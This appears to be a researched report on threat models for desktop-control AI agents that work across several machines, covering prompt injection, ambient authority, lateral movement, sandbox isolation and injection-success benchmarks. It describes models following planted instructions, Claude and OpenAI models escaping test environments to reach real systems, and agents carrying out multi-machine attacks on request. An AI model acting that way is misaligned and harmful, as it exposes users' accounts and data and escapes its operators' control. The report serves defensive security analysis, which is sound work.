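# Threat models of desktop-control agents operating across multiple machines

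## Desktop-control agents and the ways they come to run on several machines

A desktop-control agent, which developers also call a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and often by typing text commands in its terminal. Anthropic and OpenAI offer models that can do this, and Microsoft rents out Windows desktops for agents to use. Much of the demand comes from offices, where important programs can often be operated only through the screen.

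In the simplest case, one agent controls one machine, meaning a physical or virtual computer with its own operating system. By late 2026, products also let an agent log in to a second computer, a user direct agents on several computers from a phone, and a company keep a pool of cloud desktops for its agents to borrow. The damage an error or attack can do depends a good deal on which of these setups a company uses.

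### The working loop

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to enter a supplier's invoice into an accounting program. The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models. The model first requests a screenshot. It finds the invoice in one window and the accounting program in another, then requests a left click at coordinates inside the amount field. A program on the customer's side carries out the click and returns the result. The model then requests that the figure be typed and a new screenshot taken, which shows whether the figure is in the right field. The loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no further action.

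The model controls the machine only through a program that turns its requests into mouse and keyboard events. A developer can make this program refuse an action or ask a person before carrying it out. In a small example from OpenAI's developer guide, the program lets the model type one name, Mira, into a visitor-badge form and press one button, and it refuses everything else.

Real tasks need more freedom than that, and newer models can also include more actions in each reply. Claude can return several actions at once, which can complete a multistep operation within a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation to place the check before each action. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script instead of issuing single clicks. One script can contain many actions, loops and conditions, and a person who approves the script approves all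 of them.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the agent's loop as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial and may be out of date. If a dialogue box opens after the screenshot but before the click, a click meant for "Save" can land on one of the box's buttons instead.

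### Clicks and programmed interfaces

Many agents work through APIs (application programming interfaces) rather than a screen. An API is a fixed set of commands that one program offers to another. Such an agent would enter the invoice by calling a "create invoice" function with a supplier number and an amount. The accounting program can reject a call with a missing field, and its owner can leave out any function for deleting suppliers.

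A desktop does not limit the agent to a fixed set of functions. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) explains that taking screenshots, clicking, typing, scrolling and pressing keys are enough to drive a sandboxed Linux desktop. With those few actions, an agent can use almost any program a person can, including its delete button. That generality is also the selling point. Microsoft argues that many older business programs have incomplete APIs or none, and that warnings, approvals and exceptions often appear only on the screen, where an API-only agent misses them. Microsoft is promoting its own product, but the observation is plausible, since an API-only agent would not see an on-screen banner marking a supplier as blocked.

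Clicks and programmed calls can both be dangerous. Chen and colleagues point out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that a typed command, though usually easier to audit, has more direct power over files, networks and processes. Most current agents use both. Anthropic's sample request, for example, gives Claude a text editor and a command line as well as screen controls. Much of the evidence on agents in networks comes from agents that had only a terminal. That evidence applies to a desktop-control agent to the extent that the agent also has a terminal or can get the same result by clicking.

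### Terms borrowed from security

A threat model describes what one wants to protect and from whom, where an attack can enter, and what abilities the attacker is assumed to have. For example, a household that fits a stronger front-door lock against burglars but does nothing about the neighbour who holds a spare key has a threat model that includes burglars and leaves out the neighbour.

A trust boundary separates two sides that do not fully trust each other, so data and commands must be checked when they cross it. An office reception desk is one example, since visitors have to show a pass there. On a desktop, the boundary is much harder to draw. Chen and colleagues describe software environments as "mixed-trust by default". A single screenshot may contain the user's own notes, ordinary menus and text that an attacker wrote.

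Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An outsider places text or images in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. If the supplier's invoice contained an instruction in small print to change the bank details on file, a careful clerk would telephone the supplier, but an agent might just change them. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in the content it reads even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company automatically scans screenshots for such commands, but still tells developers to keep up their other precautions.

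Ambient authority means the permissions an agent has only because it runs in a session that already holds them. Similarly, someone who sits down at a colleague's unlocked computer can send mail in the colleague's name without knowing a password. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can get authority this way because it can also operate desktop programs. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guide to that feature, says that Codex can act on web pages where the user is already signed in, and that the sites may treat its clicks as the user's own.

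Lateral movement is the step from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Reach, which engineers often call the blast radius, is all the machines, accounts and data that can be accessed from a given starting point. An agent's reach begins with the ambient authority of its session and grows with each password or key it can find there, since each may open a machine or account that holds more of them.

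### Three sources of harm

In a threat model for these agents, threats can come from three sources. The first is an outsider, who may plant content for the agent to read, such as the small print on the invoice, or break into the machine or the service that directs the agent.

A person can also misuse an agent that works as intended. An employee leaving for a competitor might have it copy the customer list, or a thief might take over the account its owner uses to give it work. Confirmation prompts help against planted text, but they don't help here because the person misusing the agent is the one who answers them.

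The remaining threat is the agent itself, which can make mistakes or take actions that nobody authorised. Many of the mistakes are mundane, such as working in the wrong window, in which case OpenAI tells Codex users to cancel the task. But an agent that lacks access to a folder might also look for a colleague's password and use it, even with no attacker involved and no bad intent from the user. *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls*, a trade-press article from Help Net Security, lists both kinds of problem among the dangers of agents without boundaries, which can get into systems nobody meant them to use and amplify small mistakes throughout a workflow.

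If the agent runs under the clerk's account, the accounting program's log may show the same clerk's name and altered bank account in all three cases. Investigators would then need records from outside that program to tell which case occurred.

### Four arrangements

The starting point is an agent confined to one machine. Anthropic's reference implementation runs a small Linux desktop, with a browser and an office suite, inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer. Anthropic advises developers to give such an environment minimal privileges, keep login details out of it and restrict its internet access to a list of approved domains. OpenAI's Codex can operate a person's own desktop on macOS and Windows. The user must approve each app before Codex may operate it, and the screen-control feature cannot operate terminal programs or approve an administrator prompt.

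An agent confined to one machine shares little with agents on other machines except the vendor's model and any common network. No controller directs it, and its files and credentials stay local. It clicks only on its own machine, but its actions can have effects elsewhere. If the user is signed in to the company's mail and file storage, the agent can reach both, even though they are on remote servers.

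An agent on one machine can open remote sessions on others, much as a system administrator does. It uses either a remote desktop connection, which shows the other machine's screen in a window, or SSH, an encrypted connection for typing commands. *API Reference (PC Desktop)*, from the desktop automation library Midscene.js, describes the remote desktop method. The developer supplies a Windows machine's address, a user name and a password, and can also request the administrator's session or turn off the connection's certificate check.

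OpenAI's *Remote connections* explains that the Codex app finds candidate machines in the user's SSH configuration file. The user enables one and picks a project folder, and Codex then reads files and runs commands on that machine. The agent can therefore work on computers the user already connects to, without a new account or key.

Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions in Claude Desktop on 3P* gives the clearest account of what is sent over such a connection, although the product it describes, still in beta, is a coding agent that works on files and commands and does not control a screen. The desktop app copies the agent's engine to the remote machine and starts it there with the organisation's inference credential, which gives access to the model. Anyone who uses the same account on that machine, or has full administrator rights there, can read the credential while the engine runs, and the engine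 can keep running after the user closes the app. Anthropic therefore leaves the feature off until the organisation lists the permitted machines. The list restricts only the app, not what the user's computer can reach over SSH from a terminal, and Anthropic refers administrators to network controls to limit that. A desktop-control agent with access to a terminal on the same computer would not be restricted by the list either.

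In this second arrangement, the machines share a network route and a set of credentials, and the first machine holds or can use the keys to the rest. One model handles the whole job, so text it reads on one machine can influence what it does on the next. Files stay where they are unless the agent moves them.

The third arrangement is a controller with a device agent on each machine. The controller is a program that divides a request into tasks, sends them out and collects the results. Each device agent carries out the tasks sent to its machine. The machines form a fleet, a set of computers under common management. Codex Remote comes close to this arrangement. OpenAI describes the user's phone as the "control plane" for work on several computers, each of which runs Codex. The phone sends prompts and approvals, and each computer provides its own files, stored credentials, signed-in websites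 and screen control. The user still divides up the work, whereas in UFO3, a research system from Microsoft, software does this.

Credentials flow differently than in remote sessions. A controller does not need the password for the accounting program, only the ability to instruct the device agent, because the agent is already running in a session where the program is open. In Codex Remote, the phone and the computers must use the same ChatGPT account and workspace, and a relay run by OpenAI connects them. Each machine keeps its own files and local logins, but all of them share the account, the relay and the model. A computer can also accept remote control while controlling another computer, so the fleet does not need a central controller.

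Finally, agents can borrow desktops from a pool of identical cloud machines. The main example is Windows 365 for Agents, whose general availability Microsoft (2026) dates to the week of 1 June. *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes how an agent checks out a Cloud PC, a Windows desktop in Microsoft's data centres, does its task and checks the desktop back in for the next agent. Administrators write a provisioning policy for a team or a type of work instead of setting up each machine separately, which Microsoft notes keeps the management rules consistent across the group. According to Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*, the pool can grow with demand without anyone keeping spare hardware ready.

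Pools suit repetitive work that runs unattended. Microsoft's example is an agent that logs in to a supplier's web portal every night and then updates a business program on the desktop. The passwords come from an encrypted central store and, according to Microsoft, are never exposed to the model. The machines therefore share their settings, the management service, the model and possibly the credential store. They also have the advantage that no employee's private mail is open beside the agent's work, and the security design gives each agent its own account.

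Microsoft is already loosening some of that separation. Its *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (November 2026) announces a preview in which agents on Cloud PCs can use applications inside a company's own network, and a private preview of Cloud PCs that persist for long-running work. The first lets agents in the pool reach older systems, while the second gives up part of the benefit of assigning a desktop to an agent for only one task.

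Companies can mix the arrangements. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the builder chooses from a list of places to run the agent, including individual machines and a Cloud PC pool. The table therefore orders the arrangements by the connections they add, and a pool with tight rules may well be safer than a single agent on an administrator's laptop.

| Arrangement | Examples in late 2026 | What it adds to the one before |
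|---|---|---|
| An agent confined to one machine | Claude in Anthropic's container; Codex on the user's own computer | Starting point: the ambient authority of one session |
| An agent on one machine that opens remote sessions on others | Midscene.js over remote desktop; Codex over SSH | Credentials for further machines, and a network route to them |
| A controller with a device agent on each machine | Codex Remote (a person divides the work); UFO3 | One source of instructions for many sessions that are already signed in |
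| A pool of identical cloud desktops lent to agents | Windows 365 for Agents | The same settings on every machine, one management service, and desktops that pass from agent to agent |

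## What keeping an agent on one machine confines, and what it leaves open

Confining an agent to one machine does not remove any of the three sources of harm, which are outsiders, users and the agent itself. The extent of the damage depends on which accounts the machine is signed in to and which networks it can use, and these can differ greatly between otherwise identical machines.

### Threats that need only one machine

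*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) divides the risks of these agents into seven classes. It assumes an attacker who can put content in front of the agent, such as a web page, a spreadsheet or an error message, but cannot break into the agent's platform or alter its model. The agent works in the user's signed-in session, without the user having to sign in again between tasks. The group mainly tested OpenAI's Operator, an early browser-based agent, and found similar weaknesses in several other systems whose details it keeps confidential.

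Two of the attack classes concern what the agent reads. In interface deception, a page covers one button with another or changes after the screenshot, so that the agent clicks on something other than what it identified. In indirect prompt injection, content the agent reads, such as the small print on a supplier's invoice, contains an attacker's instructions. In a third class, remote code execution, an attacker gets their own program to run on the machine. The attacker can bring this about by leading the agent through steps that each look harmless, such as downloading, saving and opening a file.

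An attacker who sees the agent's written reasoning in a log or on the screen can also anticipate its next action. Planted content can lead an agent to skip a confirmation prompt. In the sixth class, which Jones and colleagues call identity ambiguity and over-delegation, the agent acts with the user's full rights, and the services it uses cannot tell its clicks from the user's. The last class covers harmful content and inference, such as when an agent enters private data in a form that did not need it.

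None of the seven requires a second machine, so confinement to one machine prevents none of them. It can only limit the damage.

The finding about confirmation prompts seems to conflict with Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), which calls human confirmation of irreversible actions the most effective mitigation against prompt injection. Both can be right, because the protection depends on which component asks for confirmation. Planted text can influence a model that decides which actions are risky enough to confirm, but the model cannot skip the step if the program that carries out the clicks holds every payment until a person approves it. Such a program is hard to build because it receives only the coordinates of a click and has to work out that the click will make a payment.

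### How often planted instructions succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a test in which the model operated a graphical desktop. The attacker, an automated tool called Shade from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and could improve its attacks on those same scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually have neither advantage. The test ran once without safeguards and once with probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The table gives the results for models that used extended thinking.

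| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The 0.54% average for Opus 5 is a little misleading, because all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came in one scenario. The attacker succeeded there about 15 times in 200, or 7.5% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them in that scenario would give a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). A company can't easily know in advance which of its own tasks resemble that scenario.

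Still, the improvement within 2026 is large. VentureBeat, citing a February system card, reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the nearest equivalent result for Opus 5, attacks succeeded in one scenario out of 14, or about 7%, although Anthropic may have changed the scenarios or the attacker between the two tests. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so good results for a coding agent may not carry over to one that works through the screen.

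Later models continue the trend but still have weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. The smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

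Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Anthropic ran a Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios, mixing coding, tool use and desktop work, on its own models without safeguards and on competitors' models as released to the public. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the GPT-5.6 variant Luna. OpenAI's own tests ranked Sol and Luna in the opposite order, with average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Neither set of tests isolates desktop control or estimates how often real deployments will be breached.

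Checks on outgoing actions seem to help considerably. In Anthropic's browser test, which allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 without safeguards and in none when Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The desktop figures cover the probes alone, so they do not show whether adding the classifier would work as well there.

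### Four ways one machine can limit the damage

An outsider who gets an agent to follow a planted instruction can use whatever the agent can use. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) therefore argues that a security analysis must cover the model and its credentials, tools and network access. Even a sound model can cause serious harm after one successful injection if it has too many permissions, whereas a compromised model may be harmless if it can do nothing. Confining an agent to one machine can reduce its permissions in four ways, each of which depends on a condition the company must meet separately.

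**Credentials.** A company can set up a machine with no passwords, keys or browser sessions on it, so that an attacker who takes over the agent finds none there. A computer that a person also uses almost always has some. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) points out that there is no good way to give an agent everything on a laptop except the password manager, the bank and the stored keys. Operating systems can separate user accounts, but most people do all their work in one. Alpert was writing mainly about agents that run terminal commands, but her argument applies at least as strongly to an agent with screen control, which can open any program the user can.

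Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, measured how much of this access tasks need, using OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. They counted files and system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection. An ordinary desktop exposed more than 400 system calls and 100,000 files. Across a variety of tasks, an agent called Agent S3 used roughly a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. A person doing the same tasks also used only a small share of each.

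A company could therefore withhold most of a desktop without stopping the work, at least for tasks like these. But it would have to decide what to withhold before the task starts, whereas Huang and colleagues counted what the tasks had used afterward. The number of files is also a crude measure of danger, because one file of passwords matters more than 50,000 icons and fonts, and an agent that opens only a dozen files may well need that one.

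The owner of a machine can limit an agent's network access by blocking every connection except those to a few approved addresses, provided that something outside the agent's control enforces the block. *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, summarises Anthropic's guidance that the model's behaviour is not a security control and that the infrastructure has to restrict both files and connections. The block does not limit what the agent does at an approved address. If a company approves its file-storage provider so that the agent can fetch invoices, the agent can probably also upload files there, perhaps to somebody else's account.

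Confining an agent to one machine also depends on the network block working. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records of hacking tests after OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment, or while working with one, and then got into the real systems of three organisations. Because these models were taking hacking tests, the cases give little evidence of how often an office agent would do the same, but they do show that a company should check from inside the machine whether its network block works.

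Keeping an agent on one machine gives its operator one screen to record and one power switch to stop it. Anthropic advises developers to log every action with a screenshot, to spot odd behaviour and reconstruct what went wrong. This works only if the agent cannot edit the log and a person or program reacts in time. The log also has to mark which clicks came from the agent, since other programs' logs may not. Switching off the machine stops the agent's next click, but a mail-forwarding rule that the agent set up in a cloud service will keep running.

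A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's complete state, including its files, open programs and settings. The machine's owner can restore it after an error, or start each new task from a clean copy. TClone copies the user's live desktop, lets the agent work in the copy, and then merges the result or discards it. It copied up to 4.9 times faster than KVM, a widely used virtual machine system, which matters if the agent needs a fresh copy before every risky step.

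Recovery works only if the snapshot predates the damage, the agent cannot alter the snapshot, and the damage is on the machine. Matsuoka warns that if the agent's own account can change backups or recovery settings, a restore may fail or bring the planted instruction back. A restore also cannot recall a sent message or invalidate a stolen password. Huang and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that try several approaches in parallel copies of a desktop. Each copy might submit the same form, and discarding the failed copies does not undo their submissions. They propose controlling outside effects separately and requiring approval before sensitive changes become final.

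### How actions leave the machine

The most common route off the machine is a signed-in browser. An agent that clicks "Send" in a webmail window acts on the mail server, and the message then goes to other people's computers. Stored payment details also let an agent act beyond the machine. Search Engine Journal retells a June 2026 case in which a cybersecurity expert in California found unauthorised charges on his credit card. He blamed an add-on for Claude, which he said contained instructions for the agent to buy gift accounts through the digital wallet on his computer. If he is right, the agent spent his money while running only on his computer. But this is one man's account, reported second-hand, and it is not certain what the add-on contained.

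A synchronised folder looks like any other on the desktop, but a background program copies every change to a server and from there to everyone who shares the folder. An agent that tidies up by deleting old drafts may delete them from thirty colleagues' machines within minutes. Restoring the agent's machine from a snapshot might not help, because the synchronising program may compare the restored folder with the server and delete the drafts again. The storage service's version history is a better remedy, provided that the agent's account cannot erase it.

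An agent can use a key stored in a file to access a cloud service or another desktop. On an open internal network, it may not need a key. Many companies have printers, file shares or old databases that accept connections from any computer in the building, on the assumption that a trustworthy employee is using it.

An agent confined to one machine can also act on public websites that require no login. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude needed only ordinary web access to do this, so using a machine with no accounts would not have prevented it. Anthropic rates the practical effects of these and the other cases in the report as minimal.

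Another program on the same machine can also try to use an agent. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When a programmer installed one, malware searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for AI agents on the machine, including command-line versions of Claude and Gemini, and tried to run them with their permission prompts turned off to search for valuable files. It then used the victim's GitHub login to post the stolen data in a public repository.

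The agents in the Nx case worked in the terminal and could not control the screen. A desktop-control agent would be open to the same abuse if other programs in the user's account could start it or give it instructions. The outsider therefore does not always have to get text in front of an agent during a task. Malware can use an installed agent even if its owner has not used it for weeks. Confinement to one machine offered little protection in the Nx case, because the agents and the GitHub login were both already on that machine.

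### The same agent on two virtual machines

Suppose the clerk's company creates two virtual machines with the same operating system, programs and agent. Both can open public websites, and neither can connect to the company's internal network. Machine A isn't signed in to any accounts. On machine B, an administrator has signed in to company mail and storage, and to a web page for managing staff accounts and computers. The agent opens the same invoice on each machine and follows an instruction an attacker hid in it.

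| Within the agent's reach | Machine A: no accounts | Machine B: signed in |
|---|---|---|
| Local files | The invoice and anything else the clerk copied there | The same, plus any synchronised company files |
| Public websites | Reading pages, submitting open forms, uploading files | The same |
| Company mail | None | The administrator's mailbox, messages in the administrator's name, and password-reset links for other services |
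| Company storage | None | Every file the administrator can read, change or delete, including shared folders |
| Staff accounts and other computers | None | Whatever the administration page allows, such as new passwords or changed settings |
| Effects that outlast a restored snapshot | Submitted forms and uploaded files | The same, plus sent mail, altered shared files, new accounts and changed passwords |

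The agent can do everything in the right-hand column without breaking out of its virtual machine. On machine B, it can lock half the staff out of their accounts even if the isolation software works perfectly. Signing machine B out of three services would reduce the risk more than strengthening its isolation would.

Machine A is safer, but the agent could still upload the invoice, which may be confidential, to a public website. Limiting the agent's connections to a short list of approved addresses would remove most of that risk. If the company moved both machines onto an open internal network, the agent on machine A could also reach every service that trusts any computer in the building.

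An agent confined to one machine can therefore still have broad permissions. Also, if ten machines use the same account, a thief who steals its password on one of them has the permissions of all ten. A company that wants to know how far an agent can reach should look at the agent's accounts and network connections before counting machines.

### The case for a dedicated machine, and its cost

Developers generally advise customers to give the agent a separate environment. Anthropic recommends a virtual machine or container. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google recommends a virtual machine, a container or a browser profile with limited permissions, together with a list of approved sites and a clean start for each task, according to advice quoted by Search Engine Journal. These environments do not isolate the agent equally well. A container shares the host computer's kernel, and a browser profile separates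 the agent's logins from the user's but does little if the agent can also control programs outside the browser.

Huang and colleagues object that a separate computer is expensive and inconvenient and lacks the user's current work. A cloud desktop avoids the purchase, but the user has to move files and open work to the provider. The problem is serious in the invoice task, where machine A cannot enter the invoice because it has no login for the accounting program. Somebody has to supply one, and every further login that makes the agent more useful also makes machine A more like machine B.

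Alpert is less worried about the inconvenience. She says virtual machines are a bit more annoying to set up, but they let a team give everyone the same environment and run several sessions at once. She also suggests that companies give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the people who start them. This answers much of the objection for narrow, repetitive work. For example, the agent's accounting login could allow it to enter invoices but not change suppliers' bank details. The instruction in the small print would then fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

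A separate machine with a short list of permissions is less suitable for open-ended work. A user who asks an agent to prepare next week's meetings wants it to read mail, check the calendar and find documents in shared storage, and no one can draw up a short list of permissions for that in advance. Alpert hopes that browsers will eventually let users choose which sites an agent may use and enforce that choice. TClone gives the agent a copy of the user's real desktop, including the open files and programs that a separate machine would lack. The copy also includes the user's browser sessions, so unless an administrator restricts actions outside the desktop, a rollback protects the documents on it much better than the user's mailbox.

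## How access to one desktop becomes access to others

Suppose the clerk's company has 50 desktops and an attacker controls one of them. How much further the attacker can get depends mainly on the passwords, keys and open sessions on that desktop. Security researchers study this with a graph, a diagram of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges).

### Reach as a set of paths

In a graph of access, each machine and each account is a node, and an edge runs from X to Y if control of X gives a way into Y. If an administrator has signed in on a clerk's desktop, an edge runs from the desktop to the administrator's account, because whoever controls the desktop can act in the administrator's session. If that account has administrator rights on the payroll server, another edge runs from the account to the server. The two edges form a path from the clerk's desktop to the payroll server, even though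 the clerk has no rights on the server.

The reach of a node x, written R(x), is the set of all nodes y for which there is a path from x to y, including x itself. Edges have a direction, so an administrator's computer may have paths to every desktop in the building while no desktop has a path back. Lateral movement means following these edges. Segmentation removes some of them by limiting the services each machine can connect to.

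*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied this analysis to a whole organisation and introduced the term "identity snowball" for the attack. When an employee types her password, her desktop obtains a digital ticket from a central login service and keeps it so that she need not type the password again. The desktop uses this ticket to request access to other machines in her name. An attacker who controls the desktop can use it to enter every machine where she has administrator rights and look there for other people's tickets. The attack does not need a flaw in the login service, which is supposed to let a computer act for the person signed in to it.

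Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft built their graph from 8.5 days of records from one large organisation in March 2007. It covered about 198,000 machines and 92,000 accounts, as well as security groups, which are lists of accounts that share permissions. Its roughly 4.5 million edges represented logins, group memberships and administrator rights. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those on which somebody had logged in, and found that an attacker starting from any of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others. Even if every ticket had disappeared immediately after login, the median starting machine in a smaller sample would have given access to over 700 others within a day.

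A small number of accounts and groups caused much of the problem. Most accounts logged in to very few machines, but a few logged in to many, and some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. Heat-ray, the program the paper is named after, finds edges whose removal would break up the graph and proposes removing them. An administrator rejects any change that would stop people working. One round of changes reduced the 981 dangerous starting points to 453. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, 41 were left, a reduction of 96%.

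Simpler rules worked less well. One rule limited every account with both many logins and broad administrator rights to a single machine, but more than 776 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. An account's permissions are therefore a poor guide to the damage it can lead to, because that damage also depends on who else has signed in on the machines it can access.

These figures are old, come from a single organisation, and were calculated on a graph rather than measured in real attacks. A firewall might have blocked some of the paths, but the graph also left out software flaws and passwords saved in files, both of which would add edges. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of what another company would achieve today, though that company could apply the same method to its own login records.

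### An example with 50 desktops

If all 50 desktops at the clerk's company have the same local administrator password, an attacker who obtains it on one desktop can log in to the other 49. The reach from any desktop is then 50, counting only desktops. If every desktop has its own password and no other edges join them, the reach is 1.

Now suppose the passwords are unique, but one account administers all 50 desktops and is signed in on five of them. An attacker who compromises one desktop at random has a 10% chance (5/50) of compromising one of those five, which gives access to all 50. Otherwise, the attacker gets only the one desktop. The expected reach is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 desktops.

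If an attacker compromises one of n desktops at random and the administrator account is signed in on k of them, the expected reach is (k/n) × n + (1 − k/n) × 1, which simplifies to k + 1 − k/n. Each further desktop on which the account is signed in therefore adds almost one desktop to the expected reach. This average can be misleading. With 50 desktops and the account signed in on five, the expected reach is 5.9, but the attacker reaches either one desktop or all 50. The chance of reaching all 50 rises quickly with the number of desktops the attacker compromises, and is already about 42% with five chosen at random.

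| How the company manages its 50 desktops | Chance that one compromised desktop opens the fleet | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|
| The same administrator password on all 50 | 100% | 50 |
| A different password on each, and no shared account | 0% | 1 |
| Different passwords, with one administrator account signed in on 5 | 10% | 5.9 |
| Different passwords, with an agent that leaves the administrator account signed in on all 50 | 100% | 50 |

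The example counts sessions at a single moment. If the attacker can wait, the count should include every desktop on which the administrator will sign in during the wait. A support technician who works on a different desktop each day will have used all 50 in ten working weeks. Similarly, Dunagan and colleagues ignored login times because they assumed that people would keep signing in to the same machines.

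The example also assumes that the attacker controls the whole desktop, including other people's sessions on it. An attacker who has only planted text in an invoice controls less. If the agent runs in the clerk's ordinary account, it normally cannot read the credentials of an administrator signed in on the same machine, so 10% is an upper bound unless the attacker also gains higher rights. If the agent runs in the administrator account, the attacker needs no further step.

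### What an agent adds to the graph

A person usually works at one or two computers, but an agent that installs updates or checks settings on a fleet of 50 desktops may hold sessions on all of them at once, including at night. An attacker who controls the machine the agent runs from can then reach every desktop. If the agent also leaves a usable administrator session on each desktop, an attacker who controls any one of them can reach all the others.

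Dunagan and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary maintenance scripts. The easiest way to automate a task on many machines was to log in to each with one powerful account, so an attacker on any one machine could take over the rest. They assumed any account that logged in to more than ten machines belonged to a script. An agent that manages a fleet would easily exceed that number, and would also read documents and web pages as it worked, which a maintenance script has no reason to do.

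Agents can leave other credentials behind. The model credential in Anthropic's remote coding sessions gives no access to other desktops, so its theft would do limited damage. A saved remote-desktop password, or a browser still signed in to an administration page, would be worse. If a task fails partway through, an agent may stop without signing out, which a person may remember to do.

A desktop-control agent can also use any remote-access program that a person can. Suppose the clerk keeps a remote-desktop window open to a warehouse computer to check deliveries. An agent with control of the clerk's screen can click in that window and work on the warehouse computer under the clerk's login. A graph built only from administrator rights and central login records might miss this connection, as well as any connection whose password is saved in the remote-access program. A company that gives agents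 screen control should therefore add each desktop's saved connections and open remote-desktop windows to its graph.

### Tests on small networks

An agent still has to find a path to the other machines and follow it. In *Code Agent Can Be an End-to-End System Hacker*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether agents would attack several machines when told to. Their benchmark, AdvCUA, uses three networked machines: an employee's workstation, an administration server and a business web server. The attacker is an employee or administrator who types instructions into the agent on the workstation.

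AdvCUA has 140 tasks based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used by real attackers. Forty give the agent only a malicious goal, and 74 also specify a technique. The other 26 are full attack chains, in which the agent starts on the workstation, gains higher rights, collects credentials, moves to another machine and does damage. The researchers used fixed code to check whether each attack had worked, for example by testing whether a file was gone, because they considered a language model too unreliable as a judge.

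The tests covered five agents and eight models. On the tasks that specified a technique, the best agent, Cursor's command-line tool, succeeded 69.59% of the time on average. On the full chains, the agent in Cursor's code editor had the best average, 34.62%, equivalent to nine of the 26. In many cases the attacker needed no trick to get past the model's refusals.

All these agents typed commands in a terminal. Luo and colleagues chose terminal agents partly because simulating a company network with full virtual desktops would have cost far more. The workstation could log in to other machines without a password, so the researchers had supplied some of the most important links between machines in advance. AdvCUA therefore shows more about what agents do with access than about whether they can get it. The test machines could not register some kinds of damage, such as a restart, so in those cases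 the test code only checked the agent's output for telltale commands. The models are from 2025, and later ones are considerably more capable.

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested lateral movement more directly, in a Windows directory network, where a central server manages the accounts for all machines. Their first scenario closely resembles the 10% case above. The attacker already controls a machine on which an administrator has an open session, and the agent has to obtain the administrator's credentials, move to another machine and read a protected file. The second requires more moves and depends on a reused password and a badly protected shared folder.

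The agents worked with a human expert's plan, with their own plan, or fully autonomously, with only the objective and what they could discover. The table gives the highest number of tasks completed in each case.

| How the agent worked | One open administrator session | Several moves |
|---|---|---|
| With an expert's plan | 9 of 9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1) | 6 of 10 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) |
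| With its own plan | 19 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Fully autonomously | 16 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

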